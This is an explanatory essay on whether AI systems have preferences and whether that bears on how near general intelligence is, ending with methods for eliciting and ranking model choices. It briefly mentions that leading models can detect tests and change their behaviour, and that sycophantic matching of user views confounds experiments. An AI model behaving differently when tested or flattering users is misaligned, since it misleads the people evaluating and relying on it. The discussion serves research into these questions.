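# Whether AI systems show preferences, and what that says about how near general intelligence is

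## The argument that machines do not show preferences

A preference is an attitude or disposition that favours one option over another. A person who always takes tea when offered tea or coffee has one, and most people would say the same of a cat that eats wet food and leaves dry food. Whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems have preferences was long a question for philosophers. In the mid-2020s it also became an experimental one, as researchers began to offer AI systems choices and record what they picked. The answer matters for safety, because a system might act on its preferences against its users' wishes, and for ethics, because preferences are one possible reason to owe a being moral concern. The question has also become part of the dispute over how soon anyone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

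Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Definitions differ, mainly on whether such a system needs goals of its own. Nick Beckstead, who set out the forecasts of the Future Fund, a philanthropic body, in 2022, used an economic test: for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. This test does not depend on whether the program wants anything. Some critics think that today's systems do not want anything, and that AGI is therefore a long way off.

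### Language models, prompts and agents

Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights in stages, starting with text prediction. The network receives a passage from a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Formally, it lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the true next token. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text fluently, but it is about as likely to follow a question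 with more questions as with an answer.

Further training turns the model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers commonly train a second network to predict those ratings, and adjust the model towards answers that network scores highly. They also set the model tasks with checkable answers, such as a maths problem with a known solution or code that must pass tests, and reinforce whatever led to success. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these models "reasoning systems" and credits them with particular gains in mathematics, coding and science.

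A prompt is the text that a model responds to. It usually includes standing instructions from a developer, the user's message and the conversation so far. The model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, so most differences between conversations come from the prompt. The prompt is also the usual source of assigned goals, which are goals that a user or developer gives the system. If a user prompts a model to negotiate the lowest price, that is its assigned goal, and hard bargaining is not evidence that the model cares about money.

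An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. The model then writes its next command based on that result, and the loop repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. The *International AI Safety Report* defines agents by their ability to act in the world with limited human oversight. A chatbot does nothing between questions, but the same model in a loop may take hundreds of steps after a single instruction.

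### The argument in steps

The argument from preferences to the distance of AGI runs as follows.

1. A general intelligence would show preferences.
2. Present AI systems do not convincingly show any.
3. So present AI systems are not generally intelligent.
4. So general intelligence is not near.

Few critics state the argument this plainly, and most defend only part of it. Step 2 can be read in two ways because of the word "convincingly". On the absence reading, the systems have no preferences, while on the evidence reading, they may have some, but nothing they do is good evidence of it.

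On the absence reading, step 3 follows necessarily. If every general intelligence has preferences and these systems have none, they are not general intelligences. But this reading requires showing that the systems have no preferences at all. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' own preferences to get better work out of them and found no reliable effect. This is about as direct a negative result as the field has. But they allow that preference-seeking could appear in settings they did not test or towards things they did not measure, and cost kept them from testing the newest models. Their result therefore fits the evidence reading better than the absence reading.

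There are also good reasons to be wary of positive results. A model that has learned to be helpful may simply match what its user seems to favour, which researchers call sycophancy. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) lists this among the confounds its experiments had to avoid, and adds that leading models can sometimes detect a test and adjust their behaviour to it. However, these reasons for caution do not establish step 3 by themselves. If a system might have undetected preferences, it might also be an undetected general intelligence. Ruling this out requires a stronger version of step 1, in which a general intelligence would not only have preferences but also display them clearly enough to persuade a sceptical observer.

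A negative result is weaker evidence against preferences when the test often misses real ones. Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent credence that a system has preferences, and runs a test that detects real preferences nine times in ten and gives a false alarm one time in ten. A negative result should lower the credence to 10 per cent. If the test detects real preferences only three times in ten, with the same rate of false alarms, a negative result should lower it only to about 44 per cent.

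No test could remove some doubts about whether machines have preferences. O'Reilly's *AI's desire* describes connecting AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to a smart speaker so that it asks passers-by whether they would like a game. This would be easy to build, but the columnist cannot imagine the program having "the desire to do this rather than that". The columnist thinks better hardware or software would not help, because people made the machine and have seen its insides. The column ends by asking whether this is a limit on what people can build or only on what its writer can imagine. Someone who would accept no behaviour as evidence of a preference cannot use the lack of such behaviour to measure how far off AGI is.

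Step 4 has a separate weakness on both readings, because it infers a forecast ("not near") from step 3, which describes only the present. The inference needs a premise about how fast the gap is closing, such as that it is closing slowly or that the present way of building AI does not close it at all. In 2022, for example, Beckstead assumed that AGI did not yet exist but still gave it a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the start of 2043 and a 60 per cent chance by 2100.

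### Problems and boredom

In 2022 the Future Fund, which was financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would improve its assumptions about AI. The top prize was for anyone who could move the 2043 figure below 3 per cent or above 75 per cent. FTX went bankrupt while the contest was still open, and Beckstead, who had left by then, added a note that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

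One of the fullest popular versions of the argument is an essay entered that December, which argued that AGI is not close. The essayist draws on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and weed out the errors. On this view, inquiry begins with a problem, and a problem exists only for someone who can recognise it. Dinosaurs, for example, died out without knowing they had a problem. People treat boredom as a problem and invent games to relieve it. The essayist holds that a machine does not get bored, so it would not invent games unless somebody first told it there was a problem to solve.

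The essayist writes about problems rather than preferences, but the example still depends on preference, because being bored is partly a matter of preferring to do something else. A system that preferred no state of affairs to any other would have no problems, since nothing could be wrong from its point of view. Step 2 follows from this. Step 1 comes from the essayist's view of AGI as a new kind of person, able to find new problems without end. The essayist holds that programmers will be able to build one only when they understand creativity, emotion, free will and consciousness.

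The claim about boredom, an aside in 2022, can now be partly tested. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models a choice between shorter and longer versions of a task, which the models then had to carry out. They found the models "tedium-averse", meaning that they chose the shorter version more often when the work was dull than when it was creative. This is a disposition to choose, and the researchers deliberately leave aside whether any feeling goes with it. The essayist could reply that boredom without a feeling is not boredom, but that shifts the argument from what machines do to what they feel, and anyone making it would then need a reason to think that general intelligence requires the feeling.

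The essay is weakest on timing. It rejects all probabilities for future inventions because nobody can foresee knowledge that has not yet been created. If that is right, it counts against confident long forecasts as much as short ones. The essay even grants that the necessary technology may already exist and that only the understanding is missing, and such an insight could come in any year. Its argument supports the claim that AGI will not appear from faster machines and more data alone, but its own principles rule out predicting that AGI is not near.

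### Drives and targets

In *What Does AI Want?*, Maarten Boudry draws on the philosophy of biology to answer a group of biologists and AI scholars who warned that AI systems might evolve dangerous aims. He thinks the word "goal" misleads them because it covers two different things. In his view, evolved creatures have "non-negotiable, context-invariant drives", bound up with a coherent sense of self and a deep impulse to stay alive. Programs have narrow, short-sighted targets that depend on context and involve no self or wish to survive.

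Boudry argues that natural selection separates real deception from the mere appearance of it. A moth does not know that its wing markings fool predators, but the genes behind the markings spread if the trick works and disappear if it fails. When a language model misleads a user, nothing about its own future propagation depends on whether the user believes it, so it only appears to deceive, much as a chatbot that professes love produces only the appearance of romance. In his view, today's systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and they stay idle indefinitely if nobody asks them anything. He allows that selection in the wild could give machines real drives, but only after a vast number of rounds of reproduction.

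Boudry supports step 2, on the absence reading, but not step 1. He quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who sees no reason to expect that even a superintelligent machine would do anything except wait for input. If Kaplan is right, we cannot infer from a lack of drives how intelligent a system is or how soon a better one will arrive. Boudry does not suggest otherwise; he is arguing against the fear that AI will try to dominate people.

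His argument against drives also does not yet rule out preferences. He describes a drive as something that holds in every context, belongs to a self and serves survival, whereas a preference only requires favouring one option over another. A system could reliably favour metaphors over spreadsheets without caring whether anyone switches it off. Sitting idle shows that a system does not start things, but it could still favour some options once somebody has started it. This is one reason agents matter as evidence, since a system running in a loop has many more points at which it could choose between options.

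### Can the gap close by itself?

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2020) makes an argument related to the missing premise about speed. It starts from the standard philosophical account of action, in which desires set an agent's goals and beliefs guide how it pursues them. It defines desiring something as being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this definition, a thermostat has one very specific desire, to turn on the air conditioning when its thermometer passes a certain value. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, desires to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It does not desire to win chess matches, because if it did, it would try to persuade people to play. A dog is a general agent because its desires direct it in all kinds of situations.

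Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour across diverse situations, typically by generating new desires as beliefs change. For example, a hungry rabbit that notices some salad acquires a desire to eat it. They argue that a narrow system cannot acquire productive desires on its own. Looking out of the window can correct a belief about whether it is raining, but no observation can correct a desire, so a new desire has to come either from an existing one or from outside the system. Because narrow desires yield only narrower ones, AlphaZero can get from wanting a winning position to wanting a particular pawn move, but never to wanting paper clips.

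If this argument is sound, a specialised system will never improve itself into a general agent. But Jebari and Lundborg are explaining agency, which they distinguish from intelligence, and they accept that a programmer could supply productive desires from outside. Training is an outside influence of this sort. Developers train a language model on the writing of millions of people with many different aims, which is very different from how AlphaZero began, and only experiment can show whether the model acquires anything like those aims.

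Of the writers discussed here, only the prize essayist accepts all four steps. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), told Patel in the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence" and that language models have none, so he accepts steps 1 to 3 for those models. But he denies step 4 in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), where he describes a complete artificial mind of another design as "within reach". Eric Drexler rejects step 1 in *The Resource Frame* because he thinks a system can be highly intelligent without goals of its own. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow accepts step 2 in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), but he draws a conclusion about how dangerous AI is, not about when AGI will come.

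### The order of testing

Step 2 is the easiest to test directly by experiment, so testing starts there. Researchers first need to define a preference, because the same behaviour would count as one under either Boudry's standard or that of Wang and colleagues, but not under both. They can then offer a system choices and check whether its answers are consistent or merely depend on the wording and order of the options. Consistent answers may still have no bearing on what the system does, so the next tests are whether it behaves differently when an outcome it favours is at stake, and then whether it keeps pursuing a goal when the route or the outcome changes. A system could pass these tests because of an instruction in the prompt or the character it is playing, so researchers also need to trace the preference to its source. All of this should come before returning to the question in step 1 of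 whether general intelligence needs preferences, and to the premise about speed that step 4 depends on.

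## What would count as a preference

Wang and colleagues found that models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the work was dull. Whether this is a preference depends on the definition, and economists and philosophers have given at least five. For people, the definitions usually agree. Someone who prefers tea usually chooses it, thinks it the better drink and feels some pull towards it, so there is little need to decide which of these is the preference. In a machine, one of these may be present without the others.

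### Five accounts

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that refers only to what they buy. If a shopper buys basket *x* when she could have afforded a different basket, *y*, she reveals a preference for *x*. The theory requires her to be consistent, so she must never buy *y* when she can afford *x*. On this choice account, a preference is a disposition to choose, and a consistent record of choices is enough evidence of one. The result about dull tasks would therefore show a preference if it is consistent.

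Amartya Sen criticised this account in his 1973 article *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, partly using the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose each cares only about his own sentence but follows a rule against letting a partner down. Both stay silent, and an observer who infers preferences from choices will wrongly conclude that they care about each other. An observer could make the same mistake about a language model trained to follow rules. If the model declines a request because of a rule about such requests, the refusal is little evidence of which outcome it favours.

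In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a preference as a mental state, a total comparative evaluation that ranks options by everything the agent considers relevant, including moral reasons. An agent's choices depend on its beliefs as well as this ranking. Romeo kills himself because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead, so his choice does not show that he ranked death above life with her. On this evaluation account, a researcher has to find out what a system believes about its options and whether its ranking responds to reasons. For example, the researcher could tell a model that the longer version of a dull task would save somebody an afternoon's work, and see whether its choice changes.

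What a system says about its reasons is an obvious source of evidence about them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain kinds of intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, a model that writes "I would rather do the poem" has not reported an evaluation. Their argument is a weaker objection to evidence from choices. If software starts the poem task whenever the model outputs the letter A, the experiment works whether or not the letter means anything.

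Daniel Dennett held that people can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a reasonable agent with beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. List (2025), *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's criterion that a system counts as having beliefs and desires if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". The computer scientist John McCarthy similarly argued in 1979 that even a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold and have the goal that the room should be all right. On this interpretation account, attributing an aversion to dull work to a model is justified if it helps to predict what the model does elsewhere, such as whether it rushes the dull parts of a longer job.

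Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), cite the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined desire much as Jebari and Lundborg do, by what an agent is disposed to do given its beliefs. The same action can therefore come from different combinations of desire and belief. A man who drinks from a bottle of bleach may want to die or may think it is water.

Other philosophers hold that a preference requires a particular kind of state inside the system. List defines a desire as a representation of a target state, or a ranking of such states. On this representation account, a preference is an internal state that stands for an outcome and drives action towards it. Dennett described a designer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was a good guide to the program's play, but nothing in its code represented early queen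 moves as a goal. The habit emerged from other rules working together. For Dennett, the remark could still be true. On the representation account, the program had no desire to get its queen out early. To find a desire that it did have, a researcher would need to locate an internal state, change it and see the program's choices change.

Finally, some people think that wanting has to feel like something. On this feeling account, something has a preference only if one outcome attracts it or would please it more than another. This fits thirst better than duty, since an executor can want a dead friend's estate settled without taking any pleasure in the prospect. Researchers also have no agreed test for such feelings. People's words and behaviour are decent evidence of what they feel because people have similar bodies and histories, but language models have learned from millions of descriptions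 of feelings and can reproduce them whether or not they feel anything.

### Three machines

Three systems that might count as having preferences are a thermostat set to 20°C, a chess program that scores positions and picks the move leading to the best score, and an agent told to book a cheap direct flight to Lisbon.

| Account | Thermostat | Chess program | Agent booking a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
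| Choice | Yes, if switching a heater on counts as choosing | Yes, among moves | Yes, among flights |
| Evaluation | No; it only compares a reading with a setting | Arguable; its score combines many features, but only of chess positions | Arguable; it can weigh fares against times and change its ranking when the user gives a reason |
| Interpretation | Yes, though its wiring predicts its behaviour just as well | Yes; assuming that it is trying to win is a good way to predict its moves | Yes, while the task lasts |
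| Representation | Barely; the dial setting stands for a temperature and controls the heater | Yes for good positions, no for winning matches | The prompt states the goal; whether the network also represents it and acts on it needs an internal test |
| Feeling | No evidence | No evidence | No agreed test |

On some of these accounts, a thermostat has preferences. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) points out that views like Dennett's allow very simple creatures to have attitudes without consciousness or intelligence. If a thermostat prefers 20°C, present AI systems certainly have preferences, but having preferences is then no sign of general intelligence. The feeling account has the opposite problem, as O'Reilly's column did, because no behaviour would clearly show that a system has preferences. To measure the distance to AGI by preferences,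 a critic needs a standard that a thermostat fails and that some machine could be seen to meet.

Part of the difficulty is that the table allows only yes-or-no answers. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, suggest describing agents by a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A robot vacuum that maps a room and starts up when the floor is dusty scores low on most of them, as does a sponge larva that swims towards light and looks for a place to settle. Both still differ from a grain of sand carried by a current, because they use information about their surroundings to get something done.

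A booking agent that chooses cheap flights because it was told to is only following its assigned goal. Stronger evidence of a preference would be if the agent kept choosing one airline among flights with equal fares and times, when nobody had asked for that airline. Even then, it might be choosing that airline because it was listed first.

### Why choices alone settle little

Behaviour fits far too many different preferences. This is a problem for the choice account, which seems the easiest to apply because it requires only behaviour. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah demonstrates this briefly in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He was answering a common argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will act as an expected utility maximiser. Such an agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted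 average utility.

Shah's construction works for any system. It takes the system's policy, meaning the action it takes after every possible history of events, and defines a utility function *U*(*h*, *a*) that equals 1 if the system would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The system scores 1 at every step by following its policy, and any other behaviour scores less. A robot that only twitches scores 10 over ten steps, but would score 7 if it stopped twitching after the seventh. The robot therefore perfectly maximises a utility function, although nobody would ordinarily say that it prefers anything.

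Even choices that look inconsistent can be made to fit a consistent ranking if the options are redescribed. Suppose a system picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. No ranking of the three drinks fits this intransitive cycle. But if "tea when the alternative was coffee" and "tea when the alternative was juice" count as different outcomes, the cycle disappears. Consistency therefore constrains choices only once someone has fixed what counts as the same option. Shah makes the same point about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result that an agent with consistent preferences over gambles acts as if it maximises expected utility. The theorem rules out little behaviour when each outcome is an entire history of the universe, and more when outcomes are states of the world that can recur.

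Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a stronger result. They were studying machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their mathematics applies to any agent. They split the agent into two parts. The reward function *R* represents what the agent wants by giving each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner *p* represents how the agent pursues what it wants, including its biases, by turning a reward function into a policy π. The observer sees only π, so any pair of planner and reward function for which *p*(*R*) = π fits the behaviour perfectly.

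"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves in its first theorem that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose the booking agent always takes a €90 flight at dawn over a €160 flight at midday. It might want low fares and plan well. It might want nothing and follow a fixed habit. It might have Shah's utility function, which rewards it for doing whatever it does. Or it might want high fares but plan so badly that it always picks the option it wants least. All four explanations fit every booking, and more bookings would not show which is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what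 the agent would do in every situation.

Most of their paper is about why choosing the simplest explanation fails. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself. The habit story and Shah's utility function are nearly as simple as the policy, because each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. A sensible account of a person is longer, because it has to record how strong each bias is, such as how much an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

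A perverse planner, which acts against the agent's own goals, is just as much of a problem. If we reverse both the goals and the planner in any explanation of an agent's behaviour, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is only about a line longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to decide whether the agent wants low fares or high ones.

The first theorem is firmer than the rest of this argument because it assumes nothing about program length. Program length depends on the programming language, and the results about simplicity assume a language in which basic operations are short. One could design a strange language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments.

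"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that inferring preferences from behaviour requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation cannot supply these assumptions. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share many of them. This counts against demanding that a machine prove its preferences by behaviour alone, since no human could do so either.

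### What else to require

Researchers can ask for more than a set of choices, such as a simple goal. Shah suggests that a utility function which a system explicitly represents would have to be fairly simple, and that simple utility functions usually lead to goal-directed behaviour. But requiring simplicity does not exclude his own example of a twitching robot, because "twitch as often as possible" is a very simple goal. His suggestion therefore depends mostly on explicit representation, which is a requirement about the inside of the system.

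A second requirement is that the supposed preference predict new cases. A researcher could infer from fifty flight bookings that an agent likes low fares and dislikes early starts, and use that to predict which trains it would choose. Shah's utility function cannot predict those choices because it only records what the agent does. Requiring prediction rules out such empty explanations, and researchers rely on it when they fit utilities to a model's choices. But it cannot rule out the perverse planner, which predicts exactly the same choices as the sensible one.

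Researchers can go further by examining a system's internal structure. According to List, a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not perform the action without that state, and would still perform it with that state in other similar circumstances. Researchers can seldom test this cleanly on people, but in a neural network they can record the internal activity, remove or strengthen part of it, and run the same choice again.

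Representations are fairly easy to find in neural networks. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello and never showed it a board. A separate classifier could then read from the network's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. This is good evidence that the network carries information about the board, but not yet that it has a preference, because representing a position is different from favouring it. To show a preference, a researcher would have to find a state that represents an outcome and show that changing it redirects the model's choices.

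Even with internal evidence, we have to make the modest assumption that a system favours what its machinery works to bring about. An engineer can write a chess program to maximise a score or to minimise a penalty, and the two versions can play identically. Nobody concludes that the second version hates the positions it steers towards. The perverse planner depends on rejecting this assumption, but anyone who makes it about people has no obvious reason not to make it about machines.

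### Do language models have desires?

Goldstein and Levinstein apply both the interpretation account and the representation account to language models. They think the models have robust internal representations of the world but find the evidence about desires inconclusive. Some of the models' behaviour suggests desires. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. Mei and colleagues (2024) found that the model behind an early version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers after it had played the responder. Agents provide richer evidence. A coding agent divides a large job into parts, writes a plan, runs tests and tries something else when the tests fail, and it is natural to explain this by saying that it wants the program to work.

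Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for hesitation. An agent's goals are usually assigned to it. The agents they discuss start each session with no memory of the last, which leaves little room for lasting beliefs. Training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence behaviour, and they may conflict without any single order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a prompt can change what a model does, and it is hard to see a system as pursuing a goal if the apparent goal changes with the phrasing.

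One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent. A model that writes poetry in one conversation and plays chess in another may have two sets of desires, each steady while its conversation lasts. A researcher who found a preference in one conversation could then attribute it only to that conversation's agent, and would need to study many more conversations before saying anything about the model in general. Whether the model is merely playing a role is a separate question that also arises here.

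Another reply is that one stable desire, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. A system that aims to please will act differently with a user who asks for a poem than with one who asks for a chess game. But almost anything a chatbot does might please somebody, so this explanation risks being as empty as Shah's utility function. It is useful only if it helps predict behaviour, such as what the model will do when a user would plainly be happier with a false answer.

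Goldstein and Levinstein expect the representation account to be easier to settle, since researchers have complete access to a model's internal activity. List is more willing to attribute desires now. He thinks that when beliefs and desires successfully explain what a system does, this is evidence that the system really has them, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence for gravity. His position is less permissive than Dennett's because evidence can mislead. A system might be easy to predict as an agent but turn out, on inspection, to have no states that function as desires.

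### The objection that computers only follow instructions

Some critics would not be persuaded by any of this evidence. In *Computers Don't Want*, Lance Fortnow thinks of every computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device that follows simple instructions to turn input into output. In his view, such a device has no wants, however complicated its behaviour. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from a program's code any non-trivial property of what it computes. But Fortnow thinks our failure to understand a program should not make us see desires in it. If an AI system seems to pursue goals, he regards this as a property of its training, not as evidence of independent agency.

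Fortnow is right that complexity is not evidence of desire, since the weather is complex and has no desires. His argument from instructions is weaker, as some readers pointed out in the comments when they asked whether he thinks brains do something fundamentally different from computation, and if so, what. List develops a similar reply, citing Dennett's description of a human being as about a hundred trillion cells, each of them a "mindless mechanism". If a complete description in terms of mindless parts ruled out desires, humans would not have them either.

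List adds that one system can have several correct descriptions. A neuroscientist can describe a voter's brain as cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals, while a political scientist explains the vote by what the voter wants from the government. The cellular description does not make the political one false, and it would be little use for explaining an election. In the same way, a network's arithmetic and its goals, if it has any, could both be real.

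This reply answers the objection, but it does not prove that any machine has a preference. A pocket calculator can also be described at several levels, and none of those descriptions includes a desire for correct sums. We still need to know whether describing a particular system as wanting something explains behaviour that a simpler description does not.

In his point about training, Fortnow confuses where a goal came from with whether it exists. A woman who grew up in a tea-drinking family may prefer tea entirely because of her upbringing, but she still prefers it. If by "independent" goals Fortnow means only goals that didn't come from developers and their data, he could be right that AI systems have none, but they could still have goals.

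His argument also fits badly with the claim that AGI is far away. If nothing that runs on a computer can want anything, and general intelligence requires wanting, then no computer will ever be generally intelligent.

### Having something at stake

A different objection is that machines have nothing at stake. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was writing about language, and thought a reader needs a sense of why events matter to the people in a story to follow even an ordinary one. On this view, a chatbot can rank two holidays, but which one it ranks higher makes no difference to how things go for it.

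In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues that caring begins with autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell makes its own proteins and membranes, and these keep the cell able to make more of them. If the process stops, the cell dies, so its basic goal is to carry on, and nobody had to give it that goal. A bacterium that swims towards food is pursuing that goal, even though it has no thoughts. Jaeger thinks an algorithm, by contrast, always acts on somebody's behalf, because people supply its task, its data and the computer it runs on.

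Like the 2022 prize essayist, Jaeger accepts all four steps of the argument about AGI. He builds step 1 into his definition of general intelligence, which includes setting and adjusting one's own goals. He thinks present methods cannot meet this condition at any scale, because agency depends on how a system is organised. He predicts that if anyone creates AGI, it will come from a biology laboratory.

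Jaeger's argument shows at most that living things have a kind of goal that computers lack. Like Boudry's argument about drives, it leaves room for other kinds of preferences. Many human preferences, such as liking one painter more than another, have no obvious connection with staying alive, and people sometimes act on preferences that shorten their lives. Jaeger could reply that only a creature that first had needs could develop such tastes. That may be how tastes developed in animals, but he would need to show that they cannot develop any other way. By his standard, a bacterium has goals, but a system that can compare flights and explain the comparison does not. The standard may identify something important about life, but it is an odd measure of progress towards general intelligence.

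The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related argument about consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He says living systems have "skin in the game" because they constantly work to keep themselves going, down to the individual cell. A computer produces outputs but not its own parts, just as a factory makes cars but not itself. Seth suspects that consciousness depends on this self-maintenance. His argument applies to preferences only if preferring something requires feeling, and on most of the five accounts it doesn't. It gives even less support to the claim that AGI is distant, because Seth separates consciousness from intelligence and allows that computation can produce at least some forms of intelligence.

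Most of the properties Seth discusses may also not be unique to life, as Kleiner argues in reply to him in *Defining Biological Naturalism*. For example, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, imagines a solar-powered robot that seeks light when its charge runs low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When its left leg develops a fault, it orders a new part, checks that the part is genuine and installs it. It can replace a broken processor while the others keep running, and it repairs cracks in its shell. Schwitzgebel sees no obstacle in principle to building it with ordinary engineering, and he thinks it would be autopoietic in a minimal sense.

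Schwitzgebel answers the objection that the robot depends on parts made elsewhere by pointing out that people also depend on vitamins their bodies cannot make, and sometimes order them online. Jaeger would have a stronger objection, that designers gave the robot its aim of staying in working order. He accepts that programs can imitate self-production, as cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules) have done for decades, but he doubts that an imitation could capture everything about a living system. Seth is more open to the possibility of conscious AI. In the abstract that accompanied the *Call for Commentary Proposals* on his article, he wrote that it becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

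Engineers could build a system that maintains itself and can fail, if having preferences requires only that. No artificial system could easily meet the further requirement that nobody else gave it its aims, and that requirement concerns where the aims came from rather than anything the system does or is. Having something to lose would not by itself give a system a rich set of preferences either. Schwitzgebel's robot would have something to lose, but it might favour nothing beyond a full battery and an undamaged leg.

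## Eliciting choices and checking that they are consistent

A preference should normally show in what a system chooses, whatever else having one requires. Testing therefore starts by offering the system many choices and checking whether its answers are consistent. Language models suit this kind of testing because they can answer the same question hundreds of times without remembering their last answer. It is also cheap. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on twenty models for about $800.

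### From single choices to a ranking

The options a researcher offers a model should differ in the quality under study and as little as possible in anything else. If a model picks a short poem over a long report, it may favour poetry or just brevity. In a forced choice, the researcher shows the model two options and tells it to pick one, so that it can't answer that it likes both equally. Each pair should appear in both orders, because many models have a position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears.

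So far the answers are only stated preferences, since the system says what it would choose but its choice has no consequences. People's answers to such questions often differ from what they do. To get closer to a revealed preference, the researcher has the model write "A" or "B" on the first line of its answer and then carry out that task.

The next step turns the choices into a ranking. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score and assumes that the chance of one option beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. Researchers often put the scores on the Elo scale, which chess players use for their ratings. If option *i* has the score *s*ᵢ and option *j* has the score *s*ⱼ, then

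P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)/400))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a gap of 400 points gives about 91 per cent.

Suppose a model picks A over B in 80 per cent of trials. The odds are 4 to 1, and 400 × log₁₀ 4 puts A 241 points above B. If it picks B over C in 70 per cent of trials, the odds are 7 to 3 and B is 147 points above C. A should therefore be 388 points above C, and the formula predicts that the model will pick A over C about 90 per cent of the time. The researcher can make this prediction before asking the model to choose between A and C, then test it against the model's choices.

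Now suppose the model picks A over C in only 40 per cent of trials. Chance is unlikely to explain this, even with few trials. If the true rate were 90 per cent, A would win four or fewer times in less than one in 5,000 sets of ten trials. The majority choices form an intransitive cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, but the software will still produce a ranking. With the same number of trials for each pair, the best-fitting scores put B and C level and A 70 points above them, and these scores predict the wrong rate for every pair.

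| Pair | Observed | Best-fitting ranking predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
| A over C | 40% | 60% |

The scores alone would suggest that the model mildly favours A, so researchers also count cycles. They take sets of three options and record how often the choices go round in a circle. A system that tossed a coin for every pair would produce cycles in a quarter of these sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. A rate near 25 per cent therefore suggests that there is no ranking to find. The count misses milder failures. If A had beaten C in 60 per cent of trials instead of the predicted 90 per cent, the prediction would have failed even though there was no cycle.

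Position bias can look like a preference. A model might favour A over B by 100 points but also add 300 points to whichever option comes first. It would then pick A 91 per cent of the time when A comes first, which looks like an overwhelming preference for A, but only 24 per cent of the time when B comes first, which looks like a preference for B. Showing the model both orders lets the researcher estimate the bias and subtract it.

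Real biases can be larger than this. When Wang and colleagues offered models pairs of work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points towards the first, which means it would pick the first of two tasks it otherwise rated equally about 996 times in 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 639 points towards the second. Biases on these tasks averaged 101 points for models that reason before they answer, compared with 417 for models that do not.

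### Choices between states of the world

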